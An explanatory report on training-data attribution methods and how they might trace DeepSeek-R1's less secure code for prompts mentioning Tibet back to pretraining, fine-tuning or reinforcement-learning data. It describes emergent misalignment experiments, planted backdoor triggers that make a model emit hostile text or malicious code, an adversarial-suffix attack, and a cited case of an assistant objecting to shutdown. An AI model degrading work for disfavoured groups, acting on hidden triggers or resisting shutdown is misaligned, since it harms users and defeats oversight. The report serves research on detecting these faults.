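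Outsiders can then score any public document, such as a news article about Tibet or a file of insecure code. The score estimates what would happen if DeepSeek gave that document more weight in training, but it can't show that the document was in the training data. Outsiders can test some of these estimates by fine-tuning the open model on the documents and measuring the flaw rate again.

Some developers also publish their data. Li and colleagues used public checkpoints and fine-tuning datasets for OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, so outsiders can repeat the whole analysis on those models. The results would be relevant to DeepSeek-R1 only if one of the open models also wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet.

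## What have experiments on broad behaviours found?

Researchers have tested attribution on broad behaviours mostly in fine-tuning, where retraining is practical. For pretraining data, most findings are rankings that nobody has checked by retraining.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of this work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. According to a summary by Reddy and colleagues, the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

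The teaching control shows that the same vulnerable code can have a different effect depending on the request it answers, so an investigator can't identify the cause just by searching the training data for bad code.

Emergent misalignment is also measured as a rate, like the flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code. A misaligned model still gives many good answers, so researchers sample hundreds of answers and count the harmful ones. CrowdStrike suggests that emergent misalignment may have caused the flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code. If so, insecure code would be the side effect rather than the training data.

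### A concept as the target

Kowal and colleagues developed Concept Influence, which replaces the completion in the influence formula with a direction in the model's *activations*, the numbers that a layer computes for a text. Some properties of a text correspond to such directions. For example, researchers can average the activations for answers in which a model acts like an evil character and subtract the average for ordinary answers. The result is a direction v, and its dot product with the activations for a new answer measures how strongly the property is present. Concept Influence uses this number as its target:

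f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

where a(x, θ) are the activations at one layer for the answer x. The number changes smoothly with the parameters, so the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

Kowal and colleagues also derive cheaper scores in four steps:

1. Replace the curvature matrix with the identity, as TracIn does.
2. Ignore how the parameters link the activations for one text to those for another. What remains is how strongly a training example pushes its own activations along v.
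3. Estimate that push by comparing the activations for the training answer with those for the answer the model would have written itself. The dot product of v with this difference is the *projection difference*.
4. Leave out the model's own answer. The score is then the dot product of v with the activations for the training answer, which they call the *vector filter*.

The vector filter is a form of representation similarity that compares each training example with a concept instead of a query. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference, 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for an ordinary influence function. The last two figures exclude the time to compute the curvature.

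The vector filter was therefore about 20 times faster than an influence function. The advantage might be smaller in a well-optimised scan of a large corpus, because running a model forward takes about a third of the computation needed for a gradient. Filtering DeepSeek-R1's whole pretraining corpus could still cost up to $1.8 million at the prices estimated earlier.

### Filtering half-bad datasets

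To test these scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and school mathematics with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were bad and half were harmless. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait, the researchers averaged the gradients of the five highest-rated answers into one query, used it to rank the training examples, and retrained on filtered data.

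Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on all of them. On all four datasets, Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions.

The insecure-code results are harder to interpret. Qwen's evil score after training on the full dataset was only about 1 out of 100, and Llama did not become misaligned. Training Qwen only on the top-ranked examples raised its score roughly tenfold. But half of the dataset was secure code, so a method that only separated secure from insecure examples would also have produced a more harmful training set. The tenfold rise therefore doesn't show how well the attribution scores rank insecure examples against each other.

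The vector filter worked well when the bad data resembled the behaviour, as with misaligned opinions and evil answers, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset. A wrong sum contains nothing that looks evil, so its activations may barely point along v even if training on it changes the model. Gradient-based scores worked better on this dataset because they estimate how training on an example changes the model. An investigation of the Tibetan gap could face the same problem, since the documents responsible may look nothing like insecure code.

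Investigators also have no ready-made activation direction for "less secure when the prompt mentions Tibet". They could build one from the activations for flawed and secure programs, but documents that move the activations along it might not change the flaw rate.

In one small test, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger tag appeared in the prompt. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training and identified new ones without using any knowledge of the tag. They then used these new features as targets for Concept Influence, which ranked the training examples responsible for the behaviour near the top, scoring 0.946 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. This result is encouraging, but every responsible example contained both the tag and the hostile text, which made them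 much easier to find than the scattered causes of a small drop in average quality.

### Grouping examples by feature

A list of influential examples doesn't show what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues therefore grouped the training examples using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often name these features, for example "conspiracy theories". They scored each feature by adding up the influence of all the examples that activate it.

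In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to features such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence instead gave high scores to historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. Most of the influence for these features came from the bad half of the data.

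Concept Influence scored the top feature nearly 2,000 times higher than influence functions did, but that ratio means little because one score measures a change in activation and the other a change in log-probability. Retraining is better evidence. When the researchers removed whole features instead of single examples, removing those chosen by Concept Influence changed the evil score more than removing those chosen by influence functions.

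Features are a promising way to group training data when the cause is diffuse, because a group such as "news about unrest" can appear without anyone thinking of it first. But features can overlap, as other groups can, so their scores can't simply be added.

### A dataset with few toxic examples

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they kept only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest, the instruction-following score was still 67 and the evil score was 0.8.

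The method that needed the least compute gave the best result on the most realistic data. Part of the improvement may come from training on only a twentieth of the examples, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data. Influence functions and Concept Influence also improved the trade-off, but by less.

### How much bad examples differ in their effect

In the half-bad datasets, a method can do well just by telling bad examples from good ones. Paulo and colleagues made the test harder by using only bad advice. They used the combined query described earlier to score 5,900 examples of bad career advice for their effect on OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model with twelve combinations of starting parameters and data order for each filtered dataset.

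| Fifth of the examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that recognises harmful requests and answers. Twelve models each answer 44 questions ten times, giving 5,280 answers, so the sampling error on each rate is about 0.7 points. The differences between the most influential, random and least influential fifths are much larger.

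The rise to almost 55% probably happened because the removed examples had a weaker effect than the rest and had been diluting the training set. They were still bad advice, and a model trained on them alone also became misaligned.

Compared with training on a random tenth of the examples, training on the most influential tenth raised the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by 20. The tenths in between also followed approximately the predicted order. That ordering is better evidence that the scores can work for an averaged target than finding a few extreme examples would be, because the documents behind a diffuse drop could all lie in the middle of the ranking.

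The examples were highly redundant. Training on a random 5%, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. An investigator could therefore correctly identify and remove the most influential fifth, and most of the behaviour could still remain.

Another test shows that recognising bad data and recognising influential data are different tasks. Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice and measured how well each method told them apart. They used the *AUC*, the probability that a random bad example gets a higher score than a random good one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). WildGuard reached 0.9998 and EK-FAC 0.917, yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the rate of harmful answers at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

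Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples had more influence. Influential advice was more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples for these qualities had a weaker effect than selecting them by influence. Part of the difference comes from how well the model learns the narrow task. After training on the least influential fifth, it gave bad advice in the original domain just under 80% of the time, down from about 95%.

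The ranking also depended on the model. Paulo and colleagues tested ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, and in each one, removing the most influential fifth left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But correlations between different models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for bad car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Outsiders who study a substitute for DeepSeek-R1 may therefore find documents that matter less to DeepSeek-R1.

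### From insecure code to harmful answers

Reddy and colleagues returned to the original insecure-code experiment. They used a Qwen coding model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both already misaligned by training on insecure code, and collected their clearly harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs matched the gradients of those answers.

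The insecure programs matched better on average than the secure ones. The AUC was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen, which means that for Qwen a random insecure program would match better than a random secure one only about six times in ten. The two sets of programs look very similar and neither resembles the harmful answers, so gradients can evidently link training data to a behaviour in a different domain.

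The result has two weaknesses. Reddy and colleagues didn't retrain models without the highest-scoring programs, so it isn't known whether those programs cause more misalignment than the rest. A high AUC isn't enough to establish that, as WildGuard shows. The models had also been trained on the insecure programs but not the secure ones, so some of the difference between the gradients could come from the models' familiarity with the insecure programs rather than from their being insecure.

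In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues did retrain models. They scored each example in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, by how closely its gradient matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests during an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each request.

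| Model | All data | Fifth rated least safe by a language model removed | Fifth with the highest gradient scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Nobody had planted bad examples in this dataset, and most of the removed examples looked harmless. The models mostly kept their abilities in coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The scores came from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters, which worked well as a substitute, even for other model families. Perhaps general weaknesses in safety depend on more widely shared features of the data than the ranking of bad career advice does.

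The drops of 7 to 11 percentage points are similar in size to the rise CrowdStrike measured, and they required removing about 188,000 examples. Reddy and colleagues found that the removed examples more often contained failed program runs or arithmetic in story form, but they don't claim that these features caused the problem.

Reading the training data may also work, but the evidence is weak. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gave a language model a list of signals that predict misalignment and had it remove examples containing them. In one test with GPT-4.1, fine-tuning on the filtered data raised a misalignment score by 0.09, compared with 0.13 without filtering and 0.12 with a filter that lacked the signals. But removing a random half of the data raised the score by 0.21. Since this random change had a larger effect than either filter, the 0.03 advantage over the simpler filter could easily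 be chance.

### Reasoning and facts in pretraining

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* used EK-FAC to score pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

For the smaller model, the researchers found the answer in the 500 most influential of 5 million documents for 55% of the factual questions, but for only 7.4% of the mathematics problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The most influential documents for mathematics problems more often showed how to solve that type of problem. For the larger model, explanations or programs for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for all 20 slope questions.

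Scores for problems of the same type were correlated. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this correlation, so superficial resemblance doesn't seem to be its main cause. Some of the correlation did come from how the models formatted their steps.

Insecure coding habits may work in the same way. Pasting a user's input straight into a database command is a procedure, and a document that teaches it could make many different programs slightly less secure. Averaging over many outputs should then make the document's influence easier to detect. However, StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, was about ten times overrepresented among the documents that most helped the mathematics answers, and similarly overrepresented among those that most hurt them. A single score for all such pages could hide large helpful and harmful effects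 that cancel out.

These findings about pretraining come from ranking documents by influence. The researchers scored a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so they could have missed rare documents with much more influence. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained many intermediate answers that didn't rank highly.

The researchers did retrain a 7-billion-parameter model on fine-tuning data for reasoning and reading comprehension, after removing the documents with the highest EK-FAC scores. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents or documents chosen by gradient similarity. But they measured accuracy on the same 50 questions they had used to compute the scores, so the test doesn't show that the effect extends to new questions.

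### Larger models and more abstract text

Grosse and colleagues found that influential training text became more abstract as models grew. For a response in which an assistant objected to being shut down, the top 20 texts for the 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings of words with the response but had little to do with its meaning. The top texts for the 52-billion-parameter model shared few words with it but were about wanting to survive or stay. For a joke answer about the Canadian prime minister, the smaller model's top texts mostly repeated odd phrases from the joke, while the larger model's included political satire and parodies of public figures. For simple factual questions, however, texts containing the answer ranked highly at every model size.

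These results are also rankings, produced without any retraining. If the pattern extends to DeepSeek-R1, which has 13 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, the documents that cause the Tibetan gap may contain neither the word "Tibet" nor any code.

However, they also found that a training text had a significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence to almost nothing. This suggests that an article about Tibet that contains no code should have little influence on a program. It's unclear whether this applies to a general loss of care, which might not depend on any particular words in the completion.

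### Grammar and style

The strongest retraining evidence about pretraining comes from very small models. In the grammar experiment described earlier, Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon being studied, then retrained from scratch. They did this for 15 phenomena and five starting models. Including the comparisons, they trained 270 models, using about 5,700 GPU hours.

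In all 75 combinations of phenomenon and starting model, accuracy fell more than it did after removing similar random sentences. The extra drop averaged between 3.2 and 44.4 percentage points, depending on the phenomenon. Accuracy fell less after removing sentences that shared many words with the test pairs. It also fell less after removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, in the five cases where there were enough of them.

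Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3. Many of the selected sentences had part of the relevant structure. For example, one test used sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", where "themselves" must agree with "adults", not "Victoria". In one influential training sentence, television personalities "portray themselves", with no "who" clause between the noun and "themselves".

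These results show that attribution with an averaged target can find indirect causes that a keyword search would miss, but not that the scores predict the size of the effect. The drops were largest for phenomena the models had barely learned, with a correlation of −0.78 between original accuracy and extra loss, so removing the same share of data might matter much less for a skill a model has learned thoroughly.

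Writing style is another property that no single document determines. Berdoz and colleagues trained a small model on books and traced sentences it generated back to passages in those books. To test a ranking of the passages, they trained the model for one step on the top passages and measured how much the probability of the generated sentence changed in either direction. With their method, the change grew from 98% for the top passage to 471% for the top twenty, while twenty random passages gave 43%. They conclude that the influence on style is spread across many passages. When they retrained the model without the top passages, its loss on the generated sentences rose as expected, but they tested only four sentences this way.

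### The distance to the Tibetan gap

The experiments differ in what they explained and how firmly they tested it.

| Experiment | Behaviour explained | Training data scored | Retraining test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | Evil and sycophancy scores | Four half-bad datasets and OASST1 | Yes |
| Paulo and colleagues | Rate of harmful answers | 5,900 examples, all bad | Yes |
| Reddy and colleagues, insecure code | Harmful answers | 12,000 programs, half insecure | No |
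| Reddy and colleagues, Tulu 3 | Compliance under attack | 939,343 examples | Yes |
| *Procedural Knowledge* | Factual and mathematical answers | 5 million pretraining documents | On fine-tuning data only |
| Grosse and colleagues | Single completions | At least 10 million pretraining sequences | No |
| Dai and colleagues | Grammatical accuracy | 2.4 million sentences | Yes, from scratch |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Style of single texts | Books with 2 million tokens | Yes, for four texts |

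In the misalignment tests, researchers had usually planted the bad data, which made up half or all of a small fine-tuning set. The cause of the Tibetan gap could be far rarer in the training data, or could lie in reinforcement learning, which none of these experiments covered. The behaviours were also much stronger than an eight-point gap.

A small gap makes a retraining test much harder. Removing the most influential fifth of the bad career advice reduced the rate of harmful answers by about a ninth. If removing some documents reduced the Tibetan gap by the same proportion, the gap would shrink by 0.9 points. An investigator would need about 34,000 programs with the trigger phrase and 34,000 without it from each of the two models for that change to reach two standard errors, even if results did not vary between training runs.

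There is evidence that training data affect the average security of the code a model writes. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained one model on a collection of code and another on the same collection after removing everything with detectable vulnerabilities. The second model wrote code with fewer security issues and about the same functional correctness. They chose what to remove by inspecting the code instead of using attribution scores, and they compared only overall security, not security for different groups.

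*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on code models, lists ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output. It also describes an experiment where researchers added malicious hardware-design code with a trigger to the training data. The model reproduced the malicious code when the trigger appeared. Training data can therefore cause a flaw that depends on words in the prompt, at least when somebody plants it. But no published study seems to have used training-data attribution to explain why a model writes less secure code for one group of people than for another.

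## Could attribution decide between rival explanations of the drop?

DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions Tibet, and there are at least four possible explanations. They trace the drop to different documents and different stages of training, so attribution could in principle help to choose between them.

### Four explanations

The cause could be hostile text in the pretraining data. Suppose web pages that mention Tibet or Uyghurs often contain abuse, reports of violence or careless writing. The model may learn that whatever follows these names tends to be worse, including code. The influential documents would be pretraining pages that contain the names, probably very many of them, each with a tiny effect. The gap between flaw rates with and without the trigger phrase should already exist when pretraining ends. Other companies' models should show it too if they were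 trained on the same pages.

CrowdStrike suggests instead that the effects of political training spread to coding, as a case of emergent misalignment. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. If these steps taught the model to associate the names of certain groups with something bad, it could also write worse code for those groups. In that case, the influential documents would be fine-tuning examples or reinforcement-learning answers about politics that contain no code, and the gap would appear only after this training.

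Fine-tuning data can have side effects of this kind. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published its fine-tuning data. About 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in that data came from a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. When the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction exercises in the fine-tuning data, Tulu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its performance fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, another company's model, changed little.

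DeepSeek could also have deliberately trained the model to serve some groups worse, although CrowdStrike thinks this unlikely. Attribution would then give the highest scores to a fairly small number of fine-tuning examples that pair a group's name with flawed code. In reinforcement learning, the highest scores would go to cases where the grader rated flawed programs for the group above sound ones. Attribution is least necessary for testing this explanation, because anyone with the data can search for such pairs. But finding them wouldn't prove intent, because DeepSeek might have generated its examples with an earlier model that already had the fault.

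Finally, the model may give a bad answer because the prompt makes one a plausible continuation. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and news and fiction contain many people who obstruct groups they disapprove of. In that case, the influential documents could be about censorship, sabotage or reluctant helpers, and many might mention neither the group nor code. Most would come from pretraining, and some would be fine-tuning examples about whom the assistant should serve.

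R1's written reasoning gives this idea some support. Before refusing a request for Falun Gong, the model sometimes wrote that helping "might be against policies", and then planned the program in detail. But it refused in these cases, so they don't show why it writes flawed code when it does answer. The high flaw rate for the Islamic State is also easier to explain by inference or hostile text than by training on Chinese politics.

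### Where the predictions overlap

Hostile text about a group could score highly under three of the four explanations. It could lower the quality of the code directly. It could also be the reason political training spreads to code, if the later examples build on a link between the name and crime that the model learned in pretraining. And the model may have learned from hostile text to infer that a group is unwelcome. In all three cases, removing the text would shrink the gap, so even a perfectly accurate score would be high. The score estimates how much the gap depends on the text, but doesn't show how the text causes it.

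Two causes can also each receive credit for the whole effect. Suppose the 8-point gap arises only when a model has trained on both hostile text and political examples. Removing either would close the gap, so each would receive a score of 8 points, and the two scores would add up to 16. A high score for the political examples therefore wouldn't rule out hostile text as a cause.

An investigator could test some predictions without any training data. One test would be to invent a group and describe it in the prompt as banned by the government. Pretraining can't have linked the invented name to hostile text, so a rise in the flaw rate would point to inference, or to political training that generalised from particular names to forbidden groups in general. Another test would be to keep the word "Tibet" but change the customer from an exile organisation to a government office. If the name alone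 causes the flaws, the rate should stay the same.

Political training and inference would still be hard to separate, and both could contribute to the drop. Training might teach the model a rule about forbidden groups, which it then applies to any prompt that seems to involve one.

### Attribution across training stages

DeepSeek could find the training stage where the gap appears by running the same prompts on the model saved after each stage. If the gap first appears after fine-tuning, hostile pretraining text can't be the whole cause, but it could still be necessary. To measure the pretraining text's contribution, an attribution method has to trace a fault in the final model back through reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to pretraining.

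Standard influence functions assume one loss and one dataset. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, point out that applying them to the combined data of two training stages assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both. In practice, a model partly forgets what it learned in the first stage during the second.

The attribution method SOURCE estimates how much of a document's effect survives later training. Training on a document moves the parameters slightly, and every later step changes that displacement. In a direction with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, so about e^(−ηKh) of it remains after K steps. If ηK is 10, about 90% survives where h is 0.01, but less than 0.01% where h is 1. Later training therefore erases an early document's effect in directions that the later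 data constrain (large h) and leaves it almost intact elsewhere. A careless habit from pretraining could survive if the fine-tuning data contained no coding requests for Tibet.

For two stages, the predicted change in the target f after removing a document z from the first stage is

(1/N₁) ∇f · exp(−η₂K₂H₂) (I − exp(−η₁K₁H₁)) H₁⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the subscripts give the stage, N₁ is the number of documents in the first stage, H is the average curvature during a stage and I is the identity matrix. The factor exp(−η₂K₂H₂) accounts for forgetting in the second stage. The expression in brackets keeps flat directions from dominating, as damping does. EK-FAC makes the formula practical because the exponentials can be computed separately for each eigenvalue.

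Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on two-stage training only with image classifiers. In one test, the first stage used handwritten digits rotated by four angles, and the second used a fifth angle. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining on random subsets better than influence functions and TRAK did. The largest model in the study was a 120-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained in one stage. SOURCE also treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each segment of training, which is a strong assumption for a stage as long as DeepSeek's pretraining.

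An older approach, introduced in *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020), treats fine-tuning as a search for better parameters near the pretrained ones. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined it with EK-FAC, using one curvature matrix for each stage. On a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, the method found the sources of known facts better than ordinary influence functions did when damping was low, but it still missed many.

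A top-ranked document may explain little, as another example from Bao and colleagues shows. A model with 3 billion parameters wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article said that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. The article is about the right subject but doesn't explain the mistake. The researchers scored only articles that resembled the question, so they could have missed the real cause.

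The order of the training stages also matters. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained models to prefer America and to prefer cheese, then continued with reinforcement learning. The preference for cheese mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened. After ordinary coding exercises, the preference for America was 59.5% or 77%, depending on how the earlier training had taught it. If DeepSeek's political training came before reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning may have changed its effects considerably.

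### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, removing one answer from the training data changes the model's parameters and therefore the answers it writes afterwards. Zhu and colleagues identify R1's algorithm as GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others.

An off-policy influence method from October 2025 scores mathematics problems using answers that the starting model wrote before training, instead of generating new ones for every score. This saves a lot of time, because generating the answers took about nine times as long as the forward and backward computation in one setup. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 2.66 times fewer training steps when each stage used only the best-scoring 10% of the data. This is good evidence that the scores identify useful prompts,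 but it doesn't show that they can explain a fault.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) defines the effect of a training sample as how the final model would change if that sample were left out of one update and training then continued. The method follows the change through later updates and through the new data that the changed model would generate. In two simulated robot tasks, its scores had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Including the effect on later data barely changed the results.

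Liu and colleagues also used a simplified version to filter training data for a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and the model's toxicity fell more than three times as fast as with standard training. But they ran the retraining correlation test only on the robots, over only two rounds of training, and they used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also applies attribution to PPO, to filter out faulty reasoning that a correct final answer would hide, and describes reinforcement learning as a critical gap in attribution research.

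*Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that in GRPO, a prompt's influence in one training step is proportional to √(a(1 − a)), where a is the share of sampled answers that are correct. A prompt that the model always or never answers correctly has no influence. Fine-tuning changes these shares, so a fine-tuning example can affect the final model by changing what the model learns from reinforcement learning. An attribution method that scores each stage separately would miss this effect.

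Nautiyal's experiment with the nonsense word "QZXBT" gives another reason for caution. Attribution scores picked out the training steps containing the responsible answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, without any target, worked about as well. GRPO produces larger updates when the answers to a prompt receive different rewards, and the planted reward created such differences. An investigator looking for political training could also end up with a list of the steps where the model learned the most, whatever the subject.

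### Separating the routes

One method tries to separate the ways a training example can affect a model. The linear model of refusals that Habibi and colleagues published in June 2026 uses 75 features of a language model's activations. After one training step on a fine-tuning example, they measured whether the features changed, which means that the model represents the request differently, and whether the probability of refusing changed even with the features held the same. For a feature related to religious and ethnic groups, examples of refusing harmful requests and examples of answering harmless ones changed the activations about equally, but the refusals raised the probability of refusing by a larger amount.

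This distinction could help explain flawed code. If hostile text is responsible, removing it should change how the model represents the word "Tibet". If DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for certain groups, the representation could stay the same while the output changed. But the linear model was right only 64% to 70% of the time, and in one test it was just 1.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

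Habibi and colleagues also retrained the model without examples that seemed to affect the wrong features. The retrained model was 84% accurate on 200 prompts, compared with 79.5% for the model trained on all the examples. They acknowledge that they need more training runs and a comparison with matched random removals before they can attribute the gain to their method.

### A test that could decide

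Attribution scores could be used to choose which documents to test, with retraining providing the main evidence. The test would have five steps:

1. Define groups of documents before computing any scores. They should include hostile pages about Tibet, neutral pages about Tibet, political fine-tuning examples, and flawed code written for the groups in question.
2. Score each group against the difference between the flaw rates with and without the trigger phrase.
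3. Make one version of the training data without the top group, and another without a random group matched for length, source and training stage.
4. Train a smaller model several times on the original data and on each new version, repeating all the later stages.
5. Measure the flaw rates again on new coding tasks.

Rewriting documents can be more informative than removing them. If developers replaced "Tibet" in hostile pages with the name of another region, the amount of hostile text would stay the same. If the gap then moved to the other region, that would be strong evidence that these pages contribute to it.

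The table shows the most likely result of each change if only one explanation is true.

| Change to the data | Hostile text | Political training | Deliberate training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the names in hostile pages | Gap moves | Gap may shrink | No change | Gap may shrink |
| Remove political fine-tuning examples | No change | Gap closes | No change | Gap may shrink |
| Remove flawed code written for the group | No change | No change | Gap closes | No change |
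| Remove matched random documents | No change | No change | No change | No change |

A fifth version, with both the hostile pages and the political examples changed, would show whether the two causes depend on each other. If each change alone closes the gap, the effect occurs only when both causes are present. If each change closes half the gap and the two together close all of it, the effects of the two causes add up.

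Smaller experiments show that such tests can work. In a setup close to his main experiment, Nautiyal removed the answers that had earned the planted reward and retrained the model. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three training runs, while removing an equal number of other answers changed nothing. Murray and colleagues studied a model that had learned to deny true claims, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this error to about 250 fine-tuning examples in which the model correctly denied false claims with the same wording, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Training without those examples reduced the error, as did adding examples that accepted true claims. Their retraining didn't include reinforcement learning, and both faults were much easier to measure than a gap of eight points.

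The investigator needs four flaw rates to compare the gap after removing the top group with the gap after removing the random group. At the flaw rates CrowdStrike measured, with n outputs for each rate, the standard error of the difference between the gaps is about √(0.704/n). The expected change should be about 2.8 standard errors, because a test designed for only two would miss a real effect half the time. Detecting a change of 4 points would then take about 3,500 outputs for each rate, or 14,000 in total. Detecting a change of 2 points would take about 55,000 in total.

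These numbers apply only if every training run on the same data produces the same gap. If the gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, detecting a change of 4 points would take about seven runs on each version of the data. Each run would need about 1,800 outputs with the trigger phrase and 1,800 without it. Testing the original data and two altered versions would take 21 runs and about 76,000 outputs.

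Pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would cost about $70,000 at the price per operation estimated earlier for DeepSeek, so 21 runs would cost about $1.5 million. Testing only the fine-tuning data would cost far less, because all the runs could start from the same pretrained model.

The smaller model may not show the gap. It might write insecure code so often that the trigger phrase makes little difference, or it might see too few pages about Tibet to learn the association. Inferring that a customer is unwelcome may require a more capable model. The investigator should therefore train the small model on the original data first and check for the gap. If there is none, removing documents from its training data can't show what caused the gap in DeepSeek-R1. Even if the small model has the gap, it may have learned it from different documents than DeepSeek-R1 did,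 as the weak agreement between models in Paulo and colleagues' experiments suggests.

The effect evidently doesn't require 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers. Outsiders could repeat this training with answers they sample from R1 themselves, leaving out every answer that mentions politics or one of the groups. If the new model still wrote less secure code for Tibet, R1's answers on other subjects would be enough to pass on the fault, and filtering out political content would be much less likely to remove it. The original cause in R1 would still be unknown.
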